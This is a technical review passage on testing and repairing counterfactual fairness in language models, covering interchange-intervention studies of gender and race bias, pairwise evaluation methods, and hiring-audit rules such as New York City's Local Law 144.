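The counterfactual pairs came from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of template sentences such as "The man is happy" and "The woman is happy". BERT gave the male version a higher joy rating in 90.4% of pairs. DAS found a site with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 87.7%. Because BERT's output is a number instead of a yes or no, the IIA also depends on how close two ratings must be to count as a match.

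Zur then overwrote the site with each of four vectors: the average for male sentences, the average for female sentences, the midpoint of the two, and zeros. The comparison method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict gender, deletes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats. The last column of the table is the correlation between BERT's ratings and human ratings on a standard test of sentiment.

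| Version of BERT | Male version rated higher | Average gap within a pair | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 90.4% | 3.82 | 0.692 |
| Male average | 68.8% | 0.76 | 0.647 |
| Female average | 83.9% | 1.42 | 0.644 |
| Midpoint | 75.1% | 1.10 | 0.646 |
| Zeros | 66.4% | 0.89 | 0.658 |
| Nullspace projection | 58.5% | 0.82 | 0.280 |

All four vectors cut the gap by more than 60% and lowered accuracy only slightly. The version with zeros would still have placed in the top 20 of more than 200 entries in the competition that produced the test. Nullspace projection left a similar gap but made the ratings nearly useless.

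Exact counterfactual fairness requires a gap of zero, but the four vectors left gaps of 0.76 to 1.42. The version with zeros prefers the male sentence in two-thirds of the pairs, so Zur is too generous in calling it unbiased on this corpus.

The vectors should also have worked equally well if the alignment had been exact for each of them. Zur suspects that the female average is one of the cases where the alignment fails. This is plausible, since IIA can be high even when one value works badly. The thesis also describes learning a vector, with the midpoint of BERT's ratings for "He is happy" and "She is happy" as the target, but it reports results only for the fixed vectors.

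### Pronouns in GPT-2

For GPT-2, Zur used unfinished sentences such as "The doctor said that" and "The nurse said that", and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Zur expected differences between professions other than their stereotypes to average out over many professions. They wouldn't if stereotypically female professions had something else in common, such as lower pay. The best alignment had an IIA of 0.76.

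The thesis measures surface bias as the total effect defined by Vig and colleagues, a proportional change in the he-to-she ratio between prompts. It fell from 244.4 to 8.3 with zeros, 8.7 with the male average, 12.8 with the midpoint and 16.5 with the female average. With ROME, a method that rewrites individual associations in a model's weights, it was 34.6. By this formula, 244.4 means the ratio changes about 245-fold between prompts, and 8.3 means it still changes about ninefold.

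The check for whether the edits damaged the model is hard to interpret. Zur measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where a lower value means better predictions. It was 15.69 for the original GPT-2 and 14.80 for all four edited versions. Overwriting part of a network seldom improves its predictions, and four different vectors are unlikely to improve them by the same amount. The original model's figure may come from a slightly different test.

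Zur also worried that a model could lower its surface bias without changing how it describes doctors. In "The doctor said that she will recover quickly", for instance, "she" refers to the patient. Zur read completions of 30 prompts and recorded how often the pronoun referred to the person named in the prompt. This rate, which Zur calls "underlying bias", was 0.47 for GPT-2, 0.60 for ROME, and 0.90 or 0.93 for the DAS edits.

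The rate's name does not match its definition. If the rate counts pronouns that refer to the doctor or nurse, a high value is good, because the new pronouns apply to them. But Zur treats 0.90 as evidence that the edit did not remove the underlying bias. If the rate instead counts pronouns that refer to someone else, the edits nearly doubled the problem. With 30 sentences per model, the evidence is weak under either interpretation.

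Even if GPT-2 had used "he" and "she" equally often after the ROME edit, it could still have been biased. The edited model completed one prompt with "The doctor was promoted because she had a baby", which Zur gives as an example of a bias that counting pronouns can't detect.

### Race in admissions and hiring

Nguyen and Tan's tasks are much closer to Emily's application. Each admissions prompt names one of 20 universities and gives an applicant's first name, grade average, number of campus clubs and number of strong recommendation letters. The hiring prompts cover 40 jobs and give years of experience, highest degree and number of referrals. The model must answer yes or no. The researchers drew the qualifications at random, so any link between a group's names and weaker applications would be due to chance.

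The study of race used 100 names for each of four groups. Three of the lists came from earlier work and have equal numbers of men's and women's names. GPT-4 generated the Asian names, and about a quarter of them have two parts, such as "Li Wei", unlike any name on the other lists. The models may have responded partly to that difference in form.

Nguyen and Tan studied Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct. They wanted to study the mechanism of bias, so they looked for prompts that produced it. For example, they told Gemma that the university admitted 1% of applicants, and told LLaMA not to be too harsh because the company was hiring a lot. With the chosen prompts, Gemma admitted 62% of the white applicants, 58% of the Asian, 52% of the Latino and 50% of the Black applicants. LLaMA hired 83% of the Asian applicants and 50% of the white ones. Because the prompts were selected this way,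 these rates don't measure how biased the models are in ordinary use.

Their fairness measure, BiasScore, gives each set of qualifications $q_i$ to an applicant of each race and compares the four decisions:

$$\text{BiasScore} \;=\; \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(\{D(q_i, r) : r \in \text{the four races}\}\big).$$

Here D is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and σ is the standard deviation. A profile counts as 0 if all four answers agree, 43.3 if one differs from the other three, and 50 if they split two and two. Dividing a score by 50 therefore gives the smallest possible share of profiles with unequal answers, and dividing it by 43.3 gives the largest. Race changed Gemma's answer for between 27% and 31% of profiles in admissions (a score of 13.54) and 17% to 20% in hiring (8.55). It changed LLaMA's answer for 54% to 62% of profiles in hiring (26.79).

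BiasScore is a good measure for the word-swap claim because opposite errors can't cancel each other out. LLaMA's acceptance rates in admissions differed by less than 6 percentage points between groups, yet its score of 14.20 was slightly higher than Gemma's.

### Fairness prompts

The researchers first tried adding a sentence to the prompt. An instruction not to discriminate raised Gemma's BiasScore from 13.54 to 19.60 in admissions and from 8.55 to 20.34 in hiring. Adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised it further, to 23.07 and 20.63. When the prompt included a statement against affirmative action, Gemma turned down every applicant in both tasks. Stressing that it was "very important" for race not to influence the decision had almost the same result.

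LLaMA mostly went the other way and accepted nearly everyone. Its BiasScore fell close to zero for that reason alone.

Instructions to ignore gender can fail even in large models, which might be expected to follow instructions better than small ones. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* reports that, in a Japanese corporate setting, all five of the newer models it tested remained biased towards women when explicitly told to disregard the candidate's name and gender.

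### The race subspace

Nguyen and Tan took the expected answers from the network's own outputs, as described earlier, rather than guessing how the models weigh qualifications. In one pair, the base is Scott, whom Gemma admits with a grade average of 3.46, eight clubs and two letters. The source is Deandre, who has a grade average of 1.61, no clubs and one letter. The expected answer after the swap is Gemma's answer to Scott's record under Deandre's name, which is no.

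They balanced the pairs so that the expected answer changed in about half of them, though this was not fully possible for every job. For example, Gemma showed little bias when hiring an HR specialist, so the expected answer seldom changed and even random subspaces did well.

In Gemma, the best IIA was 85% for admissions (layer 10 of 18) and 84% for hiring (layer 12), both at the final token. At the last token of the name, IIA reached only 66%. Names differ in length, so a fixed position near the name may hold different parts of the sentence in the base and the source. LLaMA's race representation seemed weaker, with a best IIA reported as 72% in the main text and 74% in an appendix.

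The label "race subspace" is too specific for the training to support, because the expected answers also include the effects of any gender or class that a name suggests. Nguyen and Tan describe how they divided applicant profiles between training and testing, but not whether they held out any names. A safer description is that the subspace carries whatever about a name affects the decision.

The subspaces are also very large, with 500 of 2,048 dimensions in Gemma and 1,000 of 3,072 in LLaMA, although three directions are enough to keep the averages of four groups apart. The researchers found that smaller subspaces debiased better, because they interfere less with the rest of the activation, but needed more training examples.

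### Removing race from the decision

Nguyen and Tan tried two edits at the final token, each at the layer with the best IIA. One averaged over all races within the race subspace, and the other projected the subspace out. As controls, they averaged the whole vector and deleted a random subspace. The table gives the BiasScore, with the change in acceptance rate in percentage points in brackets.

| Model and task | No edit | Race averaging | Race projection | Whole-vector averaging | Random projection |
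|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 (+5.0) | 2.60 (+7.6) | 11.94 (−0.8) | 0 (rejects all) |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 (+2.3) | 0 (rejects all) | 29.30 (−23.8) | 0 (rejects all) |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.20 | 9.58 (+1.1) | 9.48 (−12.7) | 30.22 (+21.8) | 1.10 (rejects nearly all) |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.79 | 37.84 (−12.5) | 0 (rejects all) | 25.01 (+9.1) | 0 (rejects nearly all) |

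The best result came from projection in Gemma's admissions task, which left unequal answers on only 5% or 6% of profiles. But in the hiring task, the same edit made Gemma reject every applicant, as did deleting a random subspace. A random subspace of 500 dimensions holds on average about a quarter of an activation's squared length, so deleting it does a lot of damage.

Averaging was more dependable. In Gemma's hiring task, it brought the four acceptance rates to between 66% and 67.5%. The BiasScore of 5.31 means that race still changed the answer for at least 10.6% of profiles, though an auditor who looked only at the acceptance rates would probably pass the model.

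In the whole-vector control, the researchers replaced each applicant's final-token activation at layer 10 with the average, and Gemma's admissions decisions hardly changed. If that activation alone determined the answer, applicants given the same average would all have received the same decision. The later layers probably retrieve the name and qualifications again from earlier tokens, which would explain why some bias remains after race averaging. It doesn't explain why race averaging cut the bias by more than half, while replacing the whole vector, which includes the race information, left most of it in place.

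In the hiring task, averaging reversed LLaMA's bias and increased it. The acceptance rate for white applicants rose from 50% to 84.5%, while the rate for Asian applicants fell from 83% to 19.75%. One possible cause is that race has opposing effects in different parts of the network. If being white lowered the score by 3 through the aligned site and raised it by 1 elsewhere, the total effect would be −2, and holding the site constant would leave an effect of +1. A hidden pathway could also produce a similar reversal.

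The smaller differences in the table may be noise. Nguyen and Tan measured unedited Gemma on ordinary admissions prompts in four separate tests and got BiasScores of 13.54, 12.04, 11.91 and 10.94.

### Using the subspace on other prompts

Nguyen and Tan then tested whether a race subspace trained on ordinary admissions prompts would still work in three new settings. They applied it at layer 11 of Gemma.

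In hiring, averaging over the admissions subspace reduced the BiasScore from 7.28 to 2.67, a larger reduction than the subspace trained on hiring had achieved, and raised acceptances by about 4 points. But deleting a random subspace also reduced the score, to 3.95, and raised acceptances by about 6 points, so some of the improvement may have little to do with race. One layer later, a random projection had made Gemma reject everyone, so a single random control can mislead in either direction.

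Rewriting the admissions profile as a bulleted list broke the edit. The BiasScore fell from 9.50 to 3.11, but acceptance rates also fell, from around 40% to between 1% and 5%. Oddly, a subspace trained on lists worked on prose, lowering the score from 10.94 to 6.44 and barely changing the acceptance rate.

The last setting stated the applicant's race explicitly. Averaging reduced the score from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the whole vector reduced it almost as much, to 5.05. Without any edit, Gemma accepted only 18.75% of the applicants described as white, compared with 57% to 71% of the others, although it had favoured white applicants when given names alone. An H with one variable for race cannot describe both results, because being white has opposite effects depending on whether race is stated or only suggested by a name.

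None of the transfers to new settings gave a useful repair in LLaMA. The admissions subspace made the model output a hire decision for every applicant, which gave a perfect BiasScore of 0 but no longer distinguished between applicants.

Nguyen and Tan remark that reducing bias is easier than achieving a high IIA. They explain that disturbing part of the race representation can weaken its effect, whereas a swap must transfer the source's race precisely enough that the patched activation still resembles a natural one. A swap must also produce one particular answer, while reducing bias requires only that four answers agree. An edit that made the model accept everyone would have a BiasScore of 0 but an IIA of about 50%, since half of the expected answers in a balanced test are no.

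Swaps in Gemma's hiring subspace did little better than chance in admissions, yet averaging over that subspace lowered the admissions BiasScore from 11.91 to 8.32 and hardly changed the acceptance rate. So a fall in bias is weak evidence that a subspace represents race.

Karvonen and Marks cite this poor transfer as a reason for taking their directions from one kind of text and testing them on another. Their edit did transfer, but they also used larger models and edited every layer and token, so it isn't clear which change improved the transfer.

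### Comparing the two studies

Both studies tried replacing the attribute with an average over groups, so it is possible to compare how much bias that edit left.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Gemma | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Zur | Zur | Nguyen and Tan | Nguyen and Tan |
| What the counterfactual changed | Gendered subject of a template sentence | Profession | First name | First name |
| Best IIA | 87.7% | 76% | 85% in admissions, 84% in hiring | 72% |
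| Bias left after averaging, as a share of the original | 29% | 5% | 42% in admissions, 62% in hiring | 67% in admissions, 141% in hiring |

The 5% figure for GPT-2 makes the result look much better than it is, because the thesis measures that bias as a ratio. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the ratio counts equally, almost half of the bias remains. The counterfactuals for GPT-2 are also the least suitable, since changing a profession changes much more than gender. BERT's template pairs are the cleanest, but they concern the mood of one short sentence rather than a decision about a person.

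IIA poorly predicted how much bias would remain after the edit. Gemma's scores on the two tasks were nearly equal, but averaging removed much more of the bias in admissions than in the other task. At 85% accuracy, the bound for an imperfect alignment allows unequal answers on up to 30% of pairs. Gemma had treated about 30% of admissions profiles unequally before the edit, so the alignment alone did not guarantee any improvement.

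Every vector in the two studies was an average or zeros, so neither study tested the one edit that the fixed-value proof covers, which is to hold the site at a value from a single real input. For Emily's application, values from several real applicants would be worth trying first, since this would need little change to Nguyen and Tan's data and code.

### Locating gender and race in other models

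Two DAS studies looked for gender in larger models, but neither tried to remove its effect. In *pyvene*, a paper on software for such experiments, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) searched Pythia-6.9B for a single gender direction. They used prompts of the form "John walked because", with 47 typically male and 10 typically female names, and the model always chose the expected pronoun. A linear probe classified gender perfectly at almost every layer and token, while DAS succeeded at far fewer. Matching pronouns to names is a normal part of English, so deleting this direction would be risky.

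*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* looked at stereotypes more directly, in six models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. In one prompt, a technician goes by "they", a customer then goes by "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. The right answer is "they". A model that copies the latest pronoun answers "she", and one that relies on the stereotype answers "he". At the best layer, the IIA for a stereotype variable was

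- 0.60 in OLMo-1B, 0.67 in OLMo-7B and 0.76 in OLMo-13B;
- 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B;
- 0.84 in Qwen2.5-7B;
- 0.90 in Gemma-2-9B.

These scores may make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the paper's examples, the base and the source both concern a technician, so they share a stereotype and swapping it should change nothing. The researchers count a swap as successful if the model answers with the stereotypical pronoun, which it might have done without the swap.

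The study's most useful finding for debiasing is that a subspace trained to carry the stereotype scored much like one trained to carry the correct link between a person and a pronoun. The subspace for copying the latest pronoun behaved differently. Erasing the stereotype might therefore make the model worse at using the pronoun a person has been given. The study also included four models of 27 to 72 billion parameters, but no DAS subspaces were trained for them because searching through the layers of the largest ones took too much compute.

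Race may be harder to locate than gender. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) used whole-activation swaps, not DAS, to change patients' gender or race in model-written case descriptions. Swapping at a single layer changed gender more readily than race. Swapping several neighbouring layers at once worked better for race, which suggests that information about race is more spread out. If the same is true of hiring decisions, an edit at one layer and one token, like the one in Gemma and LLaMA, is probably too narrow.

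## Evaluating a claim of counterfactual fairness

Suppose an employer edits the hiring model's representation of gender, then announces that the model is counterfactually fair. The employer doesn't specify which applications the claim covers, which signals of gender it concerns, or how large a difference would count as a failure. Different answers could lead to opposite verdicts, so an evaluator should settle these questions before running any tests. A reasonable procedure has six steps.

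1. State the claim and the population. For example: "For applications in English to this employer's IT jobs, changing a typical woman's first name to a typical man's changes the probability of a yes by less than 1 percentage point on average, ignoring the sign." This is a word-swap claim with a tolerance.
2. Test pairs that nobody used to find the gender site or tune the edit. The first names should be new as well as the applications.
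3. Combine every name with several templates and levels of qualification, and break the results down by each, as for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).
4. Signal the attribute both openly and by implication, for instance with a line that reads "Gender: female", with a first name, and with a women's college. In Nguyen and Tan's tests, open and implied signals gave opposite results for white applicants.
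5. Check that decisions still depend on qualifications. Some of the edits in the same study produced perfect fairness scores by rejecting everyone. The evaluator can compare acceptance rates for applicants with two and nine years of experience, before and after the edit.
6. Report the uncertainty, treating names and templates as the units. If the measured gap is 0.5 points but the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 4, the test doesn't support a claim of less than 1 point. Finding no significant gap supports it no better, since a small test may find nothing even when the gap is large.

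### Measuring the gap

For application i, let $d_i$ be the model's score with a woman's name minus its score with a man's name. Two averages over n applications are common:

$$\text{signed gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i, \qquad \text{absolute gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |d_i|.$$

The flip share is the proportion of applications for which the decision changes with the name. These measures can give very different results. Suppose the model accepts any application that scores 60 or more.

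| Application | Score with a woman's name | Score with a man's name | Difference | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 59 | +2 | yes, no |
| 2 | 59 | 61 | −2 | no, yes |
| 3 | 81 | 79 | +2 | yes, yes |
| 4 | 29 | 31 | −2 | no, no |

The signed gap is zero, and the model accepts half the applications under either kind of name. But the absolute gap is 2, and changing the name changes the outcome for half the applicants. Counterfactual fairness is a claim about individuals, so the absolute gap and the flip share are the relevant measures. The signed gap is still worth reporting because it shows who benefits. A model that gave every woman 2 extra points would have the same absolute gap, but its signed gap would be 2.

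With more than two groups, evaluators also report the spread, such as the highest group average minus the lowest. Like the signed gap, the spread of group averages can hide opposite effects. Nguyen and Tan's BiasScore avoids this by computing the spread for each application before averaging.

Even these per-person measures are averages. If the name changes the score by 20 points for one applicant in ten and not at all for the rest, the absolute gap is again 2, so an evaluator should also report the largest individual differences.

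### When the model's answers are random

Language models usually choose each token at random, according to the probabilities they have computed. Suppose the hiring model outputs "yes" 60% of the time for Emily's application, and 60% of the time for the same application from James. If an evaluator samples one answer for each, the answers will differ with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. Over many such pairs, the flip share would be about 48%, which would look like severe bias even though the model treats the two applicants identically.

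Setting the temperature to zero removes nearly all of this noise because the model always chooses its most probable token. But a change in a token's probability from 49% to 51% then counts as a flip, while a change from 51% to 99% doesn't count.

It is better to compare the distributions of the model's answers to the two versions of the prompt. If the model answers with a single word and the evaluator can read its probabilities, one run of each version is enough. Otherwise the evaluator has to run each version many times. Beckers (2025) gives a theoretical argument for this approach in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, treating each token as a truly random result of all the text before it. On this view, changing the prompt changes the conditions for every later token, so the model's answer to the original prompt does not show what it might have said to the changed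 one. The evaluator can find out what the model might have said about James by running it on James's application. This works with any commercial model because it requires no access to the sampling process.

The alternative is to hold the randomness fixed. Chatzi et al. (2025) and Ravfogel et al. (2025) did this with the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each possible token's probability, then picks the token with the highest total. If both prompts use the same random numbers, any difference between the answers is due to the change of prompt.

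Suppose now that the model accepts Emily 50% of the time and James 70% of the time.

| | Separate runs | Same random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with different answers | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of a yes for James when Emily got a no | 70% | 40% |
| Gap in acceptance rates | 20 points | 20 points |

Only the last row depends on the model alone. The two random draws could be linked in other ways that leave both acceptance rates unchanged but make the answers differ on anywhere from 20% to 80% of pairs. Beckers gives a similar two-valued example in which the model's probabilities don't constrain the counterfactual at all. If we take the random number generator literally, the model's counterfactual output may even depend on the time of day used to seed it.

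Beckers also proposes a way to favour counterfactual answers close to the actual one without the Gumbel-max trick. It excludes any other answer unless its probability rose by a larger factor than the actual answer's. This would not suit an audit in the case of Emily and James. James would always get a yes when Emily did, and would get one 70% of the time when she got a no. Overall, he would get a yes in 85% of cases, although the model accepts him in 70%.

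Evaluators should judge counterfactual fairness by comparing distributions of answers, because the definition by Kusner and colleagues compares probabilities. It holds fixed the facts about the person, not the answer the person happened to receive. Using the same random numbers for both versions still reduces the number of runs needed. To measure the difference between acceptance rates of 60% and 55% to within 5 points, an evaluator needs about 750 separate runs of each version, but only about 75 with shared random numbers. The reduction is probably smaller for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the two texts soon diverge.

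Whichever method the evaluator uses, the absolute gap and the flip share can't fall below zero, so any remaining noise inflates them. Running the same application twice without changing the name shows how large they would be for a perfectly fair model.

### From word swaps to CAFFE

Paired tests of text classifiers go back at least to Garg and colleagues, who measured the average absolute difference in predicted toxicity between a comment and its word-swapped versions. They trained their classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and measured this gap on short comments from another forum. For nontoxic comments, an ordinary classifier had a gap of 0.140. Adding a training penalty for differences in the classifier's output between a comment and its swapped versions reduced the gap to as little as 0.002.

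These figures are for 35 identity terms used in training. On terms kept out of training, the gap was 0.091 for the ordinary classifier and 0.076 with the same penalty. Replacing every identity term with a placeholder eliminated the gap on the training terms but left a gap of 0.090 on the others. An evaluator who tested only the training terms would have concluded that both methods had solved the problem, which is the main reason to hold out names in a hiring test.

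The penalty introduced errors that barely affected overall accuracy. The classifier with the smallest gap missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one had caught. In 27 of these cases, one of the researchers judged that swapping the identity term should have changed the answer, as with insults aimed at a particular group.

*Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) extended the swaps to several words at once, in texts of any length, and to attributes such as nationality, disability and religion. Chatbots return paragraphs instead of the number a classifier returns, so testing them requires deciding when two paragraphs count as the same answer.

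*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) uses an automatic measure of similarity to decide whether two answers are close enough to pass. Its framework, CAFFE, follows the format of an ordinary software test. Each test case records the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's settings, and the similarity required to pass. Recording these details is good practice because a fairness result is hard to reproduce without them.

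CAFFE generates its prompts from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of 1,508 pairs of sentences about stereotypes. GPT-4o mini reduced each pair to a topic, such as emotional sensitivity, and two groups, such as gay men and straight men. The researchers corrected the results by hand, and the model then wrote matching prompts about the two groups. The researchers chose twelve pairs of prompts for each topic and purpose because further prompts added little new vocabulary.

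The same answers can look mostly unfair or mostly fair, depending on how their similarity is measured. One study tried three similarity measures on 10,858 pairs of answers, with a pass mark of 0.9 out of 1. Under latent semantic analysis, which relies on which words tend to occur together, 75% of the pairs from GPT-4o mini failed, as did 88% from Mistral 7B and 93% from Llama 2 7B. Under a measure based on BERT's representations of the text, fewer than 10% failed for each model.

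Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it found the most "fairness bugs". This is a poor reason because a measure that flagged every pair would have found even more. They had no independent judgment of which answers were unfair, so the higher number may consist largely of false alarms. Their comparison with an earlier framework, METAL, has the same weakness. On Llama 2, the failure rate was about 32% with METAL and 94% with their framework for detecting toxicity, 68% and 99% for judging sentiment, and about 92% with both for answering questions. They took METAL's figures from its published results, and the two frameworks used different prompts and standards for failure.

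Many of the prompt pairs also warrant different answers. One pair is about how emotional sensitivity affects the lived experiences of gay men and of straight men, and thoughtful replies would probably mention different things about each. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that different answers may both be appropriate and that similar ones may hide a subtle bias, and leave the final judgment to a human tester. They don't report how often two answers to the same prompt fail the test, which would at least have shown how much of the difference was noise.

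A similarity measure can also miss an important difference when a model makes decisions. If the hiring model writes letters to applicants, an acceptance and a rejection may share every sentence except one, so the pair could pass a similarity test. The evaluator should extract and compare the decisions, then check for differences in tone separately.

### Bias in an unexpected direction

A similarity score can't show which group the model favours. Other tests check for bias only in an assumed direction, such as whether women or Black applicants score lower. Results from Wang and colleagues show why that is risky. Their hiring test is one of the broadest, covering 29 models and 177 occupations.

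They built résumés from American labour-market data and inserted a block of text stating each candidate's gender, race and disability status. Each résumé had eight versions, covering every combination. A model then saw two candidates with different qualifications and chose one, 70,800 times in all. To separate the influence of demographics from that of qualifications, the researchers fitted

$$\log\frac{\Pr[\text{select } i]}{\Pr[\text{select } j]} \;=\; \sum_d \beta_d\,\Delta d_{ij} \;+\; \delta^{\top}\Delta X_{ij} \;+\; \lambda\,\Delta p_{ij}.$$

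Each Δ is the difference between candidates i and j in a demographic attribute d, in their qualifications X, or in the order p in which they appear. The coefficient for women among instruction-trained models was 0.119. Since $e^{0.119}$ is about 1.13, this is the 13% advantage mentioned earlier. Given an equally qualified man and woman, these models would select the woman about 53% of the time. The corresponding figures are 52% for a Black candidate against a white one and 48% for a disabled candidate against a non-disabled one.

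Human employers behaved differently in the field experiments that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. Equally qualified Black applicants got 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer, while women got 4% more. An evaluator who assumed from this research that the models would penalise Black applicants, and tested only for that penalty, would have found no racial bias in most of them. An employer who tried to correct for the expected penalty by steering the model in favour of Black applicants would have made the bias worse.

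The direction of the effect also varies across models. All the instruction-trained models favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates, but the effect of disability was positive in some and negative in others. Wang and colleagues stated every attribute explicitly, so their results don't show what the same models would infer from a name.

The effect can also depend on the job application. Models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same general skills, but penalised all three groups more when the résumé had no work experience. A single average for each group mixes these effects, so tests should look for differences in both directions and report them separately by level of qualification.

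Wang and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the role of demographics. It made the preferences for women and Black candidates about five times as large and increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. They are right in absolute terms, but the weights on qualifications also grew, to between 3.4 and 4.5 times their earlier size. Before post-training, the models hardly responded to the résumés, and a model that chooses almost at random can't show much bias. Relative to qualifications, the advantage for women grew by only about 10% to 50%, and the disability penalty shrank. The absolute effect matters to an applicant, but the relative effect may be more informative for deciding whether post-training teaches models to discriminate.

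### Does counterfactual fairness just mean equal rates?

Pairs take a lot of work to make, and counterfactual fairness also needs a population graph. Comparing acceptance rates would be easier, if that were a valid check. Demographic parity requires that every group receive each answer at the same rate. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that this condition is nearly equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

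One half of their argument starts from a counterfactually fair predictor, whose answers depend only on background factors. If those factors have the same distribution among women and men, so do the answers. This is correct for the repaired score in the first section, 60 + 10U, as long as U is independent of gender.

For the other half, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and declare its output to be the background factor. They then define a new predictor that returns that factor. Changing gender doesn't change the factor, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair in the causal model they constructed.

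Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, objects that calling a number a background factor doesn't make it a cause of anything in people's lives. Silva, one of the authors of the original definition, gives a counterexample with normal distributions. A simpler one uses Emily's career. Suppose U is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and consider two possible worlds:

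- In world 1, women have 4 + U years of experience and men have 6 + U.
- In world 2, women have 4 + U years and men have 6 − U.

In both worlds, half the women have three years and half have five, while half the men have five and half have seven. An employer accepts women with five years and men with seven, so it accepts 50% of each group. Emily has five years, so her U is 1. In world 1 she would have had seven years as a man, and the employer would still have accepted her. In world 2 she would have had five as a man, and the employer would have rejected her. Every applicant in world 2 would have received the opposite decision as the other gender.

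No data on applicants can distinguish these worlds. Silva shows that doing so would require knowing the correlation between what a person would experience as a woman and as a man, which even an experiment couldn't measure because nobody is observed as both. Equal rates imply counterfactual fairness only under strong assumptions about that correlation.

The first half of the argument also has exceptions. Suppose female applicants are older on average, gender doesn't cause age, and the model gives older applicants higher scores. Changing an applicant's gender would leave her age and score unchanged, but the model would accept women at a higher rate than men. Path-specific claims also allow unequal rates because they are meant to permit some effects of gender.

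Rosenblatt and Witter state that they could choose the causal model, and they cite earlier work showing that the equivalence fails when someone else specifies it. But a claim about Emily depends on the causal model that is true of her, so Silva is right about the point that matters here. Equal rates can't establish counterfactual fairness, though unequal rates can be evidence against it if the background factors don't differ between groups.

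Other group measures have the same limitation. Garg and colleagues discuss equality of odds, which requires that, among comments with the same correct answer, a classifier be right equally often about each group. A classifier could meet this standard across all real comments and still change its answer when someone swapped the identity terms in one.

### What hiring audits measure

Laws on automated hiring mostly require rates for each group. The best-known is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. It forbids employers from screening applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The section *Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York specifies the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group to get an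 impact ratio. Groups are defined by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, or 48% and 47%, for an impact ratio of about 0.98. When race and sex are combined, the tool selects 42.0% of Black men and 52.2% of white men, a lower ratio of 0.81. The rule doesn't require margins of error, even though some groups are tiny. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

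This calculation does not compare an applicant with a counterfactual version of the same applicant. A low ratio might reflect differences in experience, and a ratio of 1 might hide opposite errors that cancel out. The required categories also omit disability, the only attribute for which Wang and colleagues found an average penalty.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ on the law, states that auditors must normally use records of real applicants and may not guess their race or sex. If there are too few records, auditors may use test data. The department sets no requirements for this data, so the exception seems to leave room for paired applications. The employer must publish the results. The law doesn't require it to act on a bad result, but other laws against discrimination still apply.

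Auditors may also pool data from several employers, even if those employers hire for different kinds of job. Suppose a tool selects 60% of women and 40% of men for one job, and the reverse for another, with equal numbers of applicants. Each sex then has an overall rate of 50%, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

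Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak but may be getting stronger. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 review, citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. By November 2026 the city department had a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. In its alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to list the automated hiring tools they use. Illinois instead prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and requires employers to give notice that they use it, under amendments in force since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

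### Matching evidence to claims

An employer could therefore comply with an audit law and still have no evidence of counterfactual fairness. Internal tests don't provide that evidence by themselves. A high IIA can be evidence of unfairness, as it was for gender in Zur's BERT. Even when an alignment supports a repair, the repaired model's answers still have to be tested.

Outside evaluators of a commercial model can usually run only the output tests, because measuring IIA and editing the gender site both require access to activations.

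| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tests on name and pronoun swaps | The word-swap claim, for the kinds of application and signals tested | Effects of gender on the applicant's career | The model's answers |
| Output tests on pairs built from a population graph | Counterfactual fairness, if the graph and its equations are right | Whether they are right | The model's answers, and data on people |
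| Selection rates by group | Equal treatment of groups on average | Whether any individual's answer would change | Records of decisions and demographics |
| IIA on held-out pairs | H predicts the effect of swaps at the aligned site | Whether the answers are fair, and whether the network normally uses that site | Activations |
| Output tests after an intervention, with random controls and a check on qualifications | The edited model meets the word-swap claim and can still judge applications | Signals and applications outside the test | Activations to make the edit, then the model's answers |
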